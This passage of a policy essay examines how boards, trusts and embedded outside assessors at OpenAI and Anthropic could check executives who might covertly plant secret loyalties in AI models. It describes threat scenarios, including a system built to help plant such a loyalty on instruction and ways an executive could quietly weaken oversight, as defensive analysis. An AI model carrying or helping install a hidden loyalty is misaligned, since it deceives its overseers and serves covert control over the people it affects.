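These readings are mostly compatible. For covert control, the part about evidence probably matters most. The 700 employees had seen no proof that the executive they were defending had tampered with a model, and many might have behaved differently if the board had shown them some. To use its power of removal against a secret scheme, a board therefore needs its own access to records and permission to show staff what it finds.

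OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the company. It received a stake of about 26% in the company, while Microsoft's was about 27%. But when the arrangement began, most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so most of the people who could remove the company's directors were company directors themselves.

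The agreement gives state officials some say over the rules, so OpenAI would at least have to persuade someone outside the company to change them. If the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, a critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI go back to the attorneys general to get the agreement modified.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

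Anthropic gives a separate body the power to choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this body as five people with no financial stake in the company. The trust is legally unusual because its trustees must serve a purpose instead of particular beneficiaries, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The purpose matches the company's own, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

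Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and rearranged its voting rights at the same time. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trust elects four of the seven directors and a general shareholder vote elects the other three. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries a majority of that general vote.

| Who holds the votes | What they control | Main limit |
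| --- | --- | --- |
| The trust | Four of seven board seats | No say in daily management or strategy |
| The co-founders, jointly | 50.1% of the general vote, and so the other three seats | The special share ends if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days |
| Ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote | The founders can outvote them |
| Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters | No say in general matters through these special shares |
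| Amazon, Google and other partners | No general votes | Their contracts may give them other rights |

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. The trust's share never expires.

Trustees serve renewable one-year terms, and the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote. This keeps the chief executive from choosing them, but three trustees working together could keep appointing like-minded colleagues indefinitely, since nobody outside the trust elects them. When Lichtenberg wrote, the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files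 Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

The trust's power over information is narrow. Its trustees get advance notice of certain major actions, such as Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). A secret loyalty planted during training would not trigger this notice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the trustees' influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice.

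The trust therefore does not approve releases and does little monitoring, so it adds little to the number of parties that must collude to keep a scheme hidden. It matters more once somebody discovers a scheme, because the directors it chose could act on the evidence even if the chief executive objected.

Critics have worried most about who can change the trust's rules. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fortune's June 2026 article also described investors' power to end the arrangement, under the heading of a "kill switch".

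In early October 2026, loops looked for such a power in the company's charter and found none. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one needed the trust's own consent. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public.

The share sale seems to have changed who could overrule the trust. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can do so if the employees join them. That would formalize what happened at OpenAI, since a chief executive with the staff behind him could win a vote instead of threatening to leave. It would still be better than letting the founders overrule the trust alone. A vote by thousands of employees to weaken a check couldn't be kept secret, and some of them would ask why the founders wanted it weakened.

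A vacant board seat can weaken the trust without any change to its rules. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and loops found the seat still vacant in October. That left three trust appointees among six directors, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. For more than four months, the trust's appointees couldn't have outvoted the other directors if Amodei had sided against them. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

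### Executives who can override a check

Boards and trusts matter because a company's internal controls often don't constrain its leaders. Banerjee and Aarne rate foreign states as the most likely attackers on AI systems and insiders as moderately likely, but they single out executives for scrutiny. A senior leader often has the authority to override a security control that an engineer would have to defeat, as well as influence over internal reviews.

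They expect the temptation to be greatest just after a sudden jump in what AI can do, when one company may have a system nobody else can match and its rules were written for weaker systems. They compare the danger to the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen.

Of these cases, Volkswagen's is the closest to a secret loyalty. Its diesel cars ran software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring emissions on the open road, in cars they had rented or borrowed. Volkswagen hadn't appointed them, wasn't paying them, and couldn't remove them. It also couldn't control what they saw, because anyone could get hold of a car. Outsiders can't get an AI company's training records in the same way.

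Companies may still need overrides in an emergency, as with break-glass access. But an executive's override could expire after a few hours, require a second approval from someone the executive doesn't manage, and alert an outside assessor. Fraud investigators blame overrides of existing controls for nearly a fifth of the cases they report, so these limits are probably worth some inconvenience.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, and it wants information security that holds up even against senior executives. It also points out that leaders might consider seizing power only if a clear opportunity appears. A safeguard that closes off the easy opportunities could therefore work without a leader ever challenging it directly.

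Removing a safeguard openly also risks exposure, because an assessor who loses access can say so. In the earlier example, if the chief executive H cancelled the outside watcher M's contract, H might still get control of the model alone but would find it harder to keep that control covert. As long as H can't remove M quietly, the threshold for covert control stays at two.

This argument assumes that people will treat the removal as a warning, but an executive can usually offer an innocent reason for it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones, but managers persuade the company that this would harm productivity. The company makes this decision openly, yet the system will later help plant a secret loyalty if someone tells it to. People could accept a series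 of small cuts to an assessor's access in the same way.

Companies could make the warning harder to explain away by saying in advance which changes count as a warning. For example, a company could promise to announce within a week if it dismissed an assessor, reduced an assessor's access, or changed who must approve a release. Outsiders wouldn't have to guess whether a change was routine, and failing to announce one of these changes would break the promise.

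### Who holds the four powers over embedded assessors

The outside assessors who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 can publish much of what they find, but the companies keep most of the powers that determine how independent the assessors are.

| Power | METR at Anthropic | The pilots at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the four organisations |
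| Pay | METR has said it doesn't take payment from AI companies for evaluations | Varies by organisation; no common outside fund |
| Information | Broad access, though Anthropic sets the exceptions and interprets the redaction rules | OpenAI agrees each scope and approves some contacts with staff |
| Removal and rules | Anthropic can end the arrangement | OpenAI decides whether to continue each pilot |

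METR is the most financially independent. It relies largely on donations, although AI companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. Goodfire is a commercial company, and OpenAI could be a valuable customer. Goodfire therefore has more to lose than METR if OpenAI is unhappy, though that doesn't mean it will soften its findings.

Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, so OpenAI could drop either assessor by letting the work finish. Not renewing a contract attracts much less attention than cancelling one, so Forethought's reply is weak here. A company could fix this by making renewal the default and publishing a reason whenever it ends an arrangement.

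The assessors are appointed and removed much as Gujarat's auditors were before the experiment, but their incentives differ. Gujarat's plants had to submit an audit, so many bought the cheapest report that would satisfy the regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to invite their assessors, largely to persuade outsiders that the companies can be trusted, and an assessor known for leniency wouldn't help much with that.

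This difference could disappear if governments made assessments compulsory without changing who chooses the assessor. A company that only needed a certificate would have a reason to look for a lenient assessor, and assessors would have a reason to be lenient. The EU's code of practice already commits its signatories to outside evaluation, with some exceptions, but leaves them to find the evaluators.

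A law modelled on the Gujarat experiment would have companies pay into a common fund. The fund would assign each company an assessor from a qualified pool, set a fee high enough for thorough work, and send a second team to repeat a random sample of the checks. Only the fund could dismiss an assessor. The pool is still small, and some assessors couldn't work on competing companies because of trade secrets, so assignments couldn't be fully random at first. The fund would also need protection from political pressure, or a government could gain the influence over assessors that companies had before.

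Even that would take only three of the four powers from the company, which would still hold the logs, the training data and the staff directory. The law would have to give assessors the right to inspect records of their choice without notice and to talk to any employee in private. It would also have to require logs that executives can't edit, because false records could mislead an assessor who had every other protection.
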